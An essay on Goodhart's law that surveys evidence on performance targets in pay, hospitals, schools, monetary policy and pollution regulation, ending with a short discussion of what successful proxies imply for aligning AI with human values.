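*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

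The best bonus for teaching basic skills depends on how that teaching affects time spent on creative thinking, which nobody can measure. Suppose an extra hour on either is worth £10 to the school. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on creative thinking, the school should pay only £5 for it, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching basic skills makes the other work easier, so that the teacher does an extra half-hour of it, the right bonus is £15. If each extra hour displaces more than an hour of creative thinking, the school should pay no bonus.

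Holmstrom and Milgrom use an extreme case to explain why homeowners who are rebuilding rarely offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time. The owner can check the completion date but can't measure the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. If the builder can shift attention freely between speed and detail, any bonus for speed will lead them to neglect detail entirely, so a fixed price is best. An employer who still wants strong incentives can monitor quality separately, as factories that pay by the piece often do, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

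### What an imperfect measure can deliver

George Baker analysed a related problem in 1992, in which the measure doesn't distinguish between situations where an action is useful and those where it isn't. Workers then put effort in the wrong places, so the employer does best with weaker incentives. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a measure by two numbers, one for its distortion and one for how much it exposes the worker to luck.

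The cost of distortion follows from a short calculation. Suppose a worker puts effort a₁, a₂ and so on into several tasks. Each unit of effort on task i adds dᵢ to the goal and yᵢ to the proxy:

G = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + …

M = y₁a₁ + y₂a₂ + …

The burden of effort on the worker, measured in money, is ½(a₁² + a₂² + …), so each extra unit on a task is more tiring than the last. If the employer pays a rate s for each unit of the proxy, the worker does more of each task until the burden of the next unit equals the pay it brings, at aᵢ = s × yᵢ.

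The numbers d₁, d₂ and so on give the direction in which effort helps the goal most, and the y's do the same for the proxy. Let θ be the angle between these directions, and choose units so that both have length 1. The worker then adds s cos θ to the goal at a cost of s²/2, which leaves

surplus = s cos θ − s²/2.

The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, and the base salary determines how the two sides share it. The surplus is largest, at ½ cos²θ, when s = cos θ. If the employer could pay directly for the goal, the angle would be zero and the surplus would be ½, so a measure at angle θ can deliver at most cos²θ of the attainable surplus. Budde (2006) derives this share in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* and credits Baker with the use of the cosine.

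At 30°, the share is 75%. For example, suppose reading lessons improve both reading and exam scores, while practice in exam technique improves only the scores. The angle is 30° if a unit of effort on technique adds 58% as much to the score as a unit of effort on reading lessons. At any pay rate, a quarter of the cost of the teacher's effort comes from exam technique. The table shows the results at different pay rates if the attainable surplus is 100.

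| Pay rate | Value of the work | Cost of the effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the best rate | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| Best rate | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| One and a half times the best rate | 225 | 169 | 56 |
| Twice the best rate | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Doubling the best rate eliminates the gain at every angle, including zero, because the loss comes from overwork, not distortion. The value of the work keeps rising with the rate, so an employer who looks only at output would see no problem. If the goal is output alone, the model contains no strong Goodhart effect at any angle below 90°. The goal falls only if it includes the burden of effort on the worker, or if some unmeasured task is essential, as for the builder.

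The simple angle can also make a measure look worse than it is. In one of Budde's examples, the employer values only the first of two tasks, but the measure counts both equally. The angle is 45°, and its squared cosine implies a share of 50%. Budde then assumes that work on either task makes the other easier, so even an ideal plan includes some of the second task, and the measure's actual share is 75%. The squared cosine gives the right answer again once the tasks are redefined so that their costs are separate and equal.

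A high correlation in past data doesn't guarantee a small angle, because the angle depends on what extra effort would do. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, describe Baker's example of a school system that tests its pupils but does not pay teachers by the results. The scores may be informative because pay doesn't depend on them, and become less so once teachers have a motive to coach. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that not tying pay to scores may not be enough, since good scores can still bring a teacher a later rise or a better class. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

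### Piece rates at Safelite Glass

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite Glass, a large American company that replaces car windows, gradually moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from the same workers producing more, and much of the rest came from attracting more able workers. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at between 20% and 36%, depending on what Lazear held constant.

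The number of windows fitted is clearly vulnerable to Goodhart's law as a target, since an installer can fit more of them by doing each one badly. According to Living Economics, a teaching website, Safelite dealt with this by making installers fix their own faulty work at their own expense. Poor work was easy to detect, and a computer system traced each job to its installer.

Suppose that, under such a rule, a careful installer fits five windscreens a day and a hurried one fits six. If one in five of the hurried jobs fails and takes as long to redo without pay, the hurried installer completes only five paid jobs a day. He earns no more than the careful one and also has to cover any other cost of the repairs. The rule changes the proxy from windscreens fitted to windscreens that stay fixed, which is much closer to what the company wants.

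Profits also rose, and each worker received about half of their own productivity increase as higher wages. The rise in profits is a useful independent check on quality, because profits would have suffered if repairs and complaints had cost more than the extra output was worth. The check is incomplete because a weak bond that matters only in a crash may go unnoticed for years, whereas a leaking windscreen will bring the customer back within weeks.

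### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000, patients in England waited an average of 244 days for a hip replacement. The government limited waits for planned hospital treatment to 18 months in 2000, 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a British health economics institute. Managers whose hospitals missed the targets were more likely to lose their jobs, and critics called the policy "targets and terror".

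Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the "targets and terror" policy. They estimated the policy's effect by how much more the share of long waits fell in England than in Scotland. According to OHE (2016), the difference was about 6 or 7 percentage points for waits over six months. The method assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is open to some doubt, because England started with more long waits and ended near the Scottish level, and it might have partly caught up without the policy.

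Hospitals could have produced such a result by manipulating their waiting lists. Propper and colleagues repeated the comparison with published and unpublished data. The estimates differed, but England improved relative to Scotland in both datasets. This supports the direction of the effect, but it can't rule out manipulation that affected both datasets.

Hospitals could also have shortened waits by taking staff or money from other care. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, looked for this and found no apparent decline elsewhere. OHE reports no sign of worse care in death rates or readmissions. However, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, classes waiting times as a fairly direct measure but mortality as an imperfect one that can raise false alarms and miss real problems. It adds that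 no usable data exist for much of the quality of clinical care.

The target probably held up well because a long wait is itself something patients want to avoid. But it gives a hospital no credit for cutting a wait from five months to one, and it can lead the hospital to treat a patient who is about to reach the limit before a more urgent patient who joined the list last week. The urgent patient might spend an extra month in pain without dying or returning to hospital, so neither quality check would detect the harm.

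### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, criticise the English system of governing by targets. They argue that it assumes both that part of performance can stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming don't matter. Ambulance response times are one of their cases.

English ambulance services had to respond to 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a second, hidden wait for a vehicle that could take them there.

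Staff also recorded which calls counted as emergencies, and could reclassify them. Suppose a service reaches 70 of 100 life-threatening calls in time. If it reclassifies seven of the late ones as less serious, its score becomes 70 out of 93, or just over 75%, which meets the target even though no ambulance arrived sooner.

Even in honest services, the target gave crews no further reason to hurry once they had missed the eight-minute mark. A service that reached three patients in seven minutes and a fourth in thirty would meet the target exactly, while one that reached all four in nine minutes would score zero, although its average response would be almost four minutes faster.

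Not everyone agrees with this verdict. A London School of Economics summary of Gwyn Bevan's own research lists ambulance response times, along with hospital waits, as targets that can work because they measure something important and are hard to manipulate. The disagreement seems to depend partly on the goal. The arrival of the first vehicle is a good proxy for a patient whose heart has stopped, because a paramedic on a motorbike may be what matters, but it is a poor guide to when a patient with a broken hip will be treated. The claim that response times are hard to manipulate is less convincing when staff can decide which calls the target covers.

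Comparisons within the UK help to separate the effect of a target from the effect of pressure to meet it. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares hospital waiting lists in England and Wales, which had similar policies and resources until 2001. After that, the main difference was how they treated hospitals that failed. Of the UK countries, only England included the eight-minute ambulance target in its public ratings, and only England met it. Pressure therefore appears to have affected the reported figures. But England's ambulance services had a stronger incentive both to improve and to manipulate their records, so the reported figures alone can't show how much sooner help arrived.

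### Two trials of teacher bonuses

Randomised trials avoid doubts about whether two countries are comparable. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2012) describes a trial in rural Kenya that randomly assigned 50 of 100 schools to a bonus programme. The programme rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' exam scores and penalised them for pupils who did not take the exams. Without the penalty, a teacher could have raised the class average by persuading weak pupils to stay at home.

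Their main paper, *Teacher Incentives*, reports that scores rose on the exams linked to the bonus but not on unrelated exams. More of the enrolled pupils sat the exams, as the penalty was meant to ensure, but just as many pupils dropped out of school as before. Teachers did not come to work more often or set more homework, but they did hold more exam preparation sessions. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* reports that these took place outside normal class hours. The gains faded after the programme ended.

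If the goal is what the unrelated exams measured, the Kenyan bonus was close to a 90° measure, because it led teachers to do extra work that did not help the goal. There is also little evidence that it harmed other learning, so this looks more like a weak Goodhart effect than a strong one, with the teachers' time as the main loss.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) studied bonuses for teachers in government-run rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The research sample was 500 schools, according to J-PAL's *Teacher Performance Pay in Andhra Pradesh, India*. Teachers earned bonuses for the average improvement in their pupils' scores on independently administered tests. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. On a bell curve, these gains would move an average pupil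 to about the 61st and 57th percentiles.

Pupils in both the Indian and Kenyan trials scored higher on the rewarded tests, but the Indian pupils also did better in subjects that carried no bonus, and on questions that required understanding as well as on routine ones. Better reading or more teaching would be expected to improve those other subjects, but drilling for a maths test would not.

Several differences could explain the contrast. The Indian bonus depended on improvement, so a teacher gained nothing from just having a strong class. Outsiders ran the tests, which made some forms of cheating harder. Questions that require understanding are also harder to prepare for without teaching the subject. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, tested and untested work may have reinforced each other in India, whereas teachers in Kenya could raise scores without changing the rest of their teaching.

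These explanations are plausible, but the trials don't provide enough evidence to choose between them. Muralidharan and Sundararaman randomly assigned some schools to bonuses based on the whole school's improvement and others to bonuses based on the improvement of each teacher's own pupils, but neither trial varied the type of test. The two programmes also differed in country, curriculum and size of reward. Measuring how much the test's design mattered would require a trial that varied the test and kept the bonus the same.

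### Unmeasured harm and stronger pressure

If Glewwe and colleagues had looked only at the rewarded exams, their programme would have seemed a success, but they also included unrelated exams, which revealed the problem. A study can't detect damage to something it doesn't record, such as a pupil's curiosity or the care a nurse takes with a frightened patient. Such things are often left out of both targets and studies because they are hard to measure. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* similarly argues that when hospitals' reported figures meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well or gaming has hidden a failure.

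Field studies also test a proxy only under the pressure actually applied to it. *Teacher Performance Pay* reports that the average bonus in Andhra Pradesh was 3% of annual pay. In the simple model, a tenth of the best pay rate delivers 19% of the greatest possible gain, and a fifth delivers 36%. Doubling a small bonus therefore nearly doubles its benefit, and the results show very little about where further increases would start to do harm.

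Larger rewards can also make new behaviour worthwhile. Suppose a teacher who leaks a test has a 1 in 20 chance of losing a job she values at two years' pay, an expected cost of 10% of a year's pay. If leaking adds 3% of a year's pay to her bonus, she has no financial reason to do it. If bonuses are ten times as large, leaking adds 30%, and she can expect to gain financially. Researchers testing the smaller bonus would find no cheating of this kind, however many schools took part.

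The same problem affects any organisation that is rewarded or penalised according to its own figures, from a hospital to a firm that must measure its pollution. England cut its limit on hospital waits from six months to 18 weeks after the early years covered by Propper and colleagues' first comparison. A hospital might meet the six-month limit by organising its operating theatres better, but then run out of such improvements and cut corners to meet the 18-week limit. Evidence that patients came to no measurable harm under the first limit can't show whether hospitals cut corners under the second.

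## Monetary and environmental targets over decades

Most of the field studies of pay and service targets covered only a few years, which may be too short for people to find every way to game a measure. Central banks and environmental regulators have pursued some targets for decades. Their records include the case that gave Goodhart's law its name.

### Britain's money supply

British inflation rose above 20% in the mid-1970s. Interest rates affect prices only after a long delay, so officials trying to reduce inflation looked for an indicator that would respond sooner. They chose the money supply, mainly a broad measure called M3, which includes bank deposits as well as cash. From late 1976 they used £M3, a version limited to sterling.

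The reasoning depends on velocity, which is national income divided by the money supply:

national income = money × velocity.

If velocity is predictable, limiting the growth of money limits the growth of national income in cash terms, and so eventually inflation. Hansard (1988) gives the official figures for M3.

| Year | 1963 | 1971 | 1974 | 1976 | 1980 | 1983 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
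| Velocity | 2.94 | 3.21 | 2.55 | 3.30 | 3.75 | 3.15 | 2.47 |

The velocity of money changed little during the 1960s, and Bank of England economists concluded that their money-demand equations were accurate enough to guide policy. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974) tested equations fitted to data from 1963 to 1971 against the next ten quarters. The equations underpredicted M3, a broad measure of money, in nine of those quarters. Between autumn 1971 and early 1974, M3 grew by about 75%, while M1, a narrower measure that excludes savings deposits, grew by only about 20%.

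Hacche attributed most of the error to banking reforms in September 1971, which removed ceilings on lending and led the main banks to compete for large deposits. Sometimes a company could earn more on a deposit than it paid on a loan. A company that borrowed £1 million at 10% and deposited it at 11% would make £10,000 a year and add £1 million to M3 without buying anything.

The relationship therefore broke down before Britain published its first monetary target in July 1976, and Goodhart had presented the paper containing his law a year before that. The immediate cause was a change in what banks could do, although officials were also paying more attention to money by then. So M3 is not a simple case of a reliable measure failing because the government made it a target, as the usual explanation has it.

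Later events fit the law better. In the 1970s a control nicknamed the "corset" penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and banks responded by arranging credit that didn't appear on their own books. Measured money grew more slowly, but borrowers still got their loans. The economist Michael Artis had seen the general problem much earlier. Goodhart and Lewis write in *Michael John Artis* that he suggested tight monetary policy itself encourages new lenders to grow outside the banks.

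The government removed the corset in 1980, and lending returned to the banks. The banks also moved into mortgages and began paying interest on more of their deposits. Velocity fell every year from 1980 to 1987. A forecast based on the 1987 money supply that assumed velocity had stayed constant since 1980 would have overestimated national income by 52%.

In his October 1986 lecture *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor of the Bank of England admitted that the government had met only two of its last six annual targets for £M3, one of them after raising the target. Inflation, which the targets were meant to reduce, had nevertheless fallen to about 3%.

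This was possible partly because officials did not try very hard to meet the £M3 target. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, recalls that the government cut interest rates in July 1980 although £M3 was still growing faster than its target. The economy was by then in recession, and forcing £M3 back to its target would probably have made it worse. Britain's experience shows that £M3 was unreliable, but not how much damage a government would have done by insisting on meeting the target.

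Hotson, who worked at the Bank at the time, also disputes that the targets relied on a stable relationship between money and income. The Bank's economists could find no simple equation for M3, according to an internal note of 1977. Officials instead used an accounting identity, in which growth in £M3 depended on government borrowing, sales of government debt outside the banks, bank lending and flows from abroad. A target for £M3 therefore pressed the government to borrow less, and Hotson thinks its main purpose was to restrain public spending. If so, falling velocity mattered less than economists usually suppose, because the targets could restrain spending whether or not money predicted prices.

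The Thatcher government also hoped that the targets would persuade people to expect lower inflation. *The 1981 Budget* points out that this strategy required the government to hit its targets. Britain stopped publishing targets for £M3 in 1987.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why such relationships fail. He argued that the equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, and that people decide partly by what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the equations. A model can therefore forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for choosing another.

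One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for output to be higher and unemployment lower when inflation is high. Imagine a baker who sees the price of bread rise. If only bread has become more valuable, she should bake more, but if all prices are rising together, she has no reason to. She can't tell which it is, so she responds partially. Averaged over all producers,

output above trend = w × b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

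Here b is how strongly producers respond to a price rise that they know to be specific to their own product. The weight w is the share of unexpected price changes that are specific in this way:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of price differences between products and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level.

Suppose the two variances are equal and b is 1, so w is one half. If people expect inflation of 2% and it turns out to be 4%, output rises 1% above trend. An economist who studies years in which average inflation was 2% will find that two extra points of inflation go with 1% more output, and may advise the government to aim for 4%. But once people expect 4%, output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic and σ² triples, w falls to a quarter, so a surprise of the same size has half its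 former effect on output.

The same reasoning applies to money. The equations from the 1960s described what companies and banks did when lending was restricted and large deposits at the main banks earned little, and these decisions naturally changed after 1971. But we can't work out from Lucas's argument how much they would change. His examples also concern expectations about policy, whereas the British reforms mainly changed what banks were allowed to offer.

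Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of policy when a government follows a rule that people understand, because they can study how behaviour depends on the rule. This is more optimistic than Goodhart's law, since it implies that a relationship can become stable again under a new policy, as long as the policy itself doesn't keep changing.

### Targeting inflation directly

New Zealand adopted a formal inflation target around 1990, and Britain followed in 1992. Under this system, the government or central bank announces a desired rate of inflation, and the central bank sets interest rates to reach it. Since the end of 2003 the Bank of England's target has been a 2% annual rise in the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of a large basket of goods and services.

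The CPI is much closer to the goal than the money supply is. If the goal is to keep the cost of the CPI's basket of goods and services stable, the index measures it by definition. But people want money to keep its value for the things they buy themselves, and the index is still a proxy for that. For example, the British CPI leaves out most of the costs of owning a home, and a poor family that spends most of its income on food and heating can face much higher inflation than the average.

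A government can also lower the price index without controlling inflation. If it subsidises household energy, measured prices fall, but people pay the difference through taxes. A cruder method is to misreport the figures. After Argentina's government took control of the national statistics office in 2007, official inflation was around 10% for years while independent estimates were more than twice as high, and the International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013. Most countries with inflation targets protect their statisticians better, and the central bank doesn't compile the index used to judge its performance.

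The British record was good for nearly three decades, with inflation averaging about 2%. British inflation then rose to 11.1% in October 2022, while inflation peaked at 10.6% in the euro area and 9.1% in the United States. British inflation returned to 2% in May 2024 but had risen to 3.8% by the summer of 2025.

The CPI still worked as a measure in these years, rising when living costs rose. The failure was in forecasting and controlling inflation. Because interest rates work slowly, central banks set them using inflation forecasts, which have replaced the money supply as a guide. In May 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation of about 2.5% at the end of the year, but the actual figure was 5.4%.

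The return to 2% also hides a lasting loss of purchasing power. British prices rose by 21% in the three years to May 2024, compared with 6% if the Bank had met its target throughout. An inflation target requires the Bank to slow price rises, but not to reverse past overshoots. People whose wages or savings had not kept up with prices were still worse off when inflation was back at 2%.

Economists disagree about how much credit or blame inflation targeting deserves. In 2003 Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets with thirteen that had not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had started higher there, and after allowing for this Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit. Some economists blame the inflation of 2021–2023 mainly on energy prices and shortages, which no target could have prevented.

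Some critics, including the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King, say that central banks should have watched the money supply more closely. In the United States, broad money grew by about a quarter in the year to February 2021, shortly before inflation rose sharply. However, Hansard (1986) records British broad money growing by 18% a year when inflation was about 3%. Inflation rose to around 10% by 1990, so money growth may have been a useful warning then too, but a signal that can come four years early is hard to use as a target.

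Successful control also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C all winter, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days but the indoor temperature stays the same, so the two are uncorrelated in the records. In the same way, the correlation between interest rates and inflation may vanish because the central bank is controlling inflation successfully. Under Goodhart's original wording, this would be a collapse, even though the bank is still meeting its goal.

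### Sulphur dioxide at the chimney

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. Early American rules limited its concentration in the air near the ground. Many power companies responded by building very tall chimneys, which lowered the concentration nearby but carried the pollution to other states.

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990. From 1995, the program limited the total weight of sulphur dioxide that power stations could release. The eventual cap was about half their 1980 emissions. Each plant had to hold a permit, called an allowance, for every ton it released, and plants could trade allowances.

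Plants measure their emissions with instruments in the chimney that record the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas at least every 15 minutes. Multiplying the two gives the weight of sulphur dioxide emitted. Diluting the smoke with air doesn't lower this figure, because doubling the flow halves the concentration. Switching off an instrument doesn't help for long either, because gaps in the data must be filled with increasingly high estimates, and the plant needs allowances for those estimated emissions too.

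Annual emissions fell from about 17 million tons in 1980 to about 5 million in 2010, well below the cap. Independent measurements of rain support the claim that the reductions at the chimney were real. The amount of sulphate falling in rain over the eastern United States dropped by around 40% between about 1990 and the late 2000s. The program did not cause all of the reduction, because cheaper rail transport made low-sulphur coal more attractive, and later regulations and cheap natural gas also reduced emissions.

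### Car emissions in a laboratory

European regulators measured the fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions of cars in a laboratory. A professional driver took each model through a fixed series of speeds on rollers, and the laboratory calculated both figures from the exhaust. For about a decade the results appeared mainly on labels and in advertisements. After 2007 several countries also based taxes on them, and regulators used them to check whether carmakers met a new European limit.

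Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied how well the test reflected fuel use on the road once so much depended on it. In a 2019 version of the paper, they compared the official figures with records of 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test. The gap was still no more than about 20% in 2006, but it reached almost 55% for cars released in 2014, which averaged less than 4 litres per 100 kilometres in the laboratory and about 5.9 on the road.

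Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured improvement since the new policies began was false. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could affect the size of the gap in any one year, but it would explain the gap's growth only if their driving had changed. The gap still grew when the researchers compared versions of the same model and allowed for driving distance and season. Allowing for the age of the cars reduced the growth from about 41 to 34 percentage points.

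Carmakers paid the firms that ran the tests, and the rules did not clearly forbid them to modify the test car. To improve the result, they could tape over joins in the bodywork, remove the side mirrors and overinflate the tyres. The gap between official and real-world fuel use grew for every major brand, but its size did not come to vary more between models. The ratings may therefore still have shown reasonably well which cars used less fuel, even as they became a poor guide to how much each one used. That would give some help to a buyer choosing between two cars, but not to a regulator trying to reduce total emissions.

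Buyers may even have benefited. The paper's simulations suggest that gaming saved carmakers the cost of meeting the limit honestly, and that buyers gained more from the resulting lower prices than they lost by being misled. The harm was mostly to the climate, so the customers best placed to notice the false figures had little to gain from stopping them.

Volkswagen went further and broke the law. In September 2015 American regulators announced that some of its diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory tests from signs like the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary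 roads.

American test rules were more detailed than European ones, but they did not prevent the fraud, because the software only had to detect when a car was being tested. Europe has since introduced a more realistic laboratory test, road tests for nitrogen oxides, and meters in new cars that record fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much on the road as in the test, largely because their owners charged them less often than the test assumed.

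### Automated air monitors in China

Chinese local governments used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which set targets and rewarded those that met them, as VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) explains. During the 2010s the central government replaced self-reporting with automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing.

Cities changed their monitors on different days. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after each change, in 654 comparisons. Real pollution varies with the weather and the season, but there is no reason for it to jump on the day a city changes its monitors. A jump that appears across many cities and dates must therefore come mainly from the reporting.

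Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automatic monitoring and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

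The manipulation continued after monitoring was automated. In 2016 officials in Xi'an blocked the air intakes of monitoring stations with cotton gauze, and a court later jailed several people. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026) discusses newer research on pollution control in China and describes evidence that collusion with monitors developed after a reform and led to under-reporting.

### What the lasting measures have in common

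The measures that lasted were only a few causal steps from the harm. A ton of sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney is already pollution, whereas the money supply affects prices only through the decisions of banks, companies and households, any of which can change. Each additional step gives people another way to move the measure without moving the goal. Even a short chain can allow this, as when tall chimneys lowered local pollution readings without reducing emissions.

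Continuous measurement, such as by instruments in a power station's chimney, stops polluters from cutting emissions only while they are being tested. The old European test cycle for cars took about 20 minutes, so a carmaker could design a car to do well for just that long. Some American air monitors have a similar problem because they record particles only one day in six. Using satellite data, the economist Eric Zou found that the air in those places was dirtier on the days when the monitors were off.

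It also helps if the people being judged cannot alter the reading, though they may still own the instrument. American power companies own and run their chimney monitors, but they must test them regularly and publish hourly data, and they lose money when data are missing. Even with an official test, Volkswagen cheated on emissions for years before it was detected.

These features usually occur together, so a handful of cases can't show which matters most. The Chinese study comes closest to isolating one of them, because the air and the pollutant stayed the same on the day of the switch and only the reporting changed. Even there, the new system was both automatic and harder for local officials to influence.

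A measure with all three features can still leave out much of what people care about. The Acid Rain Program counted every ton equally, but a ton released upwind of a large city harms far more people than one released over the ocean. Trading could therefore move pollution to places where it did more harm without raising the total. Inflation stayed close to target in many countries in the years before 2008, while banks built up debts that the CPI did not reflect and that caused the financial crisis.

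## What successful proxies imply for human values and AI

Sulphur dioxide and blood cholesterol are much easier to define than a good life. Many AI researchers worry about Goodhart's law because a capable AI system might pursue a proxy for human values much harder than any hospital manager pursues a target. Whether the evidence from ciphers or cholesterol drugs is relevant to that worry depends on which claim it is meant to refute.

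### What one success refutes

The one-time pad seems to be a proxy that holds up under any amount of optimisation pressure. If so, it refutes the claim that every proxy fails under enough pressure, but the narrower claim that every proxy for human values fails could still be true.

Because some proxies have held up under optimisation, we can't argue that proxies for human values will fail simply because all proxies do. Anyone who relied on that argument now needs a reason specific to human values.

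People also have to know that a proxy is good before they rely on it. Shannon's proof showed this for the one-time pad. For cholesterol, researchers had to give drugs to tens of thousands of people and count the heart attacks. It would be risky to test a formula for human values the same way, by giving it to a powerful AI system and seeing what harm results.

Some goals may also be more vulnerable to Goodhart's law than others. Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* makes this point with a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. Suppose the factory first makes 100 pieces, of which 90 are usable nails, and then under heavy pressure makes 1,000 pieces, of which 10 are usable. A goal of usable nails falls from 90 to 10. An odd goal, equal to twice the number of pieces minus the number of usable nails, rises from 110 to 1,990, although the proxy started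 out equally far from both goals.

Armstrong argues that people who invoke Goodhart's law assume the true goal is of the first kind. That assumption is probably right for human values. A participant in the discussion suggested that people already live in unusually favourable conditions, so drastic changes made for some other purpose are more likely to hurt them than to help. If so, a proxy's success with an arbitrary goal is weak evidence about proxies for human goals.

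Armstrong is more hopeful, concluding that an agent has a reason not to maximise its proxy if it knows the proxy becomes harmful at the extreme. A commenter replied that this rules out very little, because the agent can switch to a different extreme policy that nobody has warned it about.

### Which cases people hear about

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid residents a bounty for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began breeding rats. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with this story. Hardly anyone would remember the bounty if it had simply reduced the number of rats. The article's other examples, about two dozen in all and ranging from school tests to addiction, are also failures. That is reasonable in an article about failure, but it means the list can't show how often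 proxies fail.

Selective reporting could make proxies seem to fail much more often than they do. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 proxies fail, and writers describe half of the failures but only one in 100 of the successes. Readers will then find 50 failures and 9 successes, and may conclude that about 85% of proxies fail when the true figure is 10%.

People also tend to stop calling a measure a proxy when it works well. A driver wants petrol in the tank and pays according to the number on the pump. The station's owner would profit if the pump overstated the amount, so inspectors test the pumps. Drivers rarely think of the number as a proxy, and a search for examples of Goodhart's law is unlikely to find it.

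Other biases have the opposite effect and make proxies look more successful than they are. A measure that people game skilfully looks like a success until somebody discovers the gaming, as Volkswagen's emissions results did for years. People may also start treating the proxy as the goal, which *Value capture* describes happening with personal values, and then nobody complains that the proxy has failed. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

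Collections of cases that researchers chose by a fixed rule, regardless of outcome, are more informative. Proxies did well in the Kaggle contests and less well among fast-tracked cancer drugs, so an overall failure rate for proxies wouldn't mean much.

The familiar stories about Goodhart's law may mislead readers about the kind of problem it is, as well as how often it occurs. Charlie Steiner observes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that in most examples, people were wrong about what pursuing a proxy would lead to. The officials in Hanoi, for instance, clearly wanted fewer rats. Steiner doubts that there is such a definite goal in the case of human values, though these stories make it natural to assume that there always is one.

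### Good nails without a definition

Markets are the best candidate for connecting the known cases to human values. In the story about the Soviet nail factory, planners rewarded total weight instead of the number of nails and got nails like lumps of steel. In a competitive market, a carpenter whose nails bend buys another brand next time and warns other carpenters. *Why Agent Foundations?* credits competition and reputation with basically solving the problem of producing good nails, although no one ever defined a good nail.

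Wentworth calls such an arrangement a pointer, meaning something that picks out what people value without anyone having to write it down. He suggests that AI researchers could look for a pointer to human values instead of a formula for them. A critic objected that a nail factory's revenue is a good guide to quality only in normal conditions. Wentworth replied that the pointer was the whole system of competition and reputation. Economists have a mathematical theory of efficient markets, so they know when that system fails, for example if a factory owner is clever enough to get around it.

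Nails suit this system unusually well, because the buyer soon notices a bad one and loses little by it. When buyers can't judge quality, a market can collapse, as the economist George Akerlof showed in 1970. Suppose used cars are worth anything from £0 to £2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, but only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of £2,000 all the owners will sell, but the average car is worth only £1,500 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At £1,500 the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average car still on offer is worth only £1,125 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold, even though every sale could have benefited both sides.

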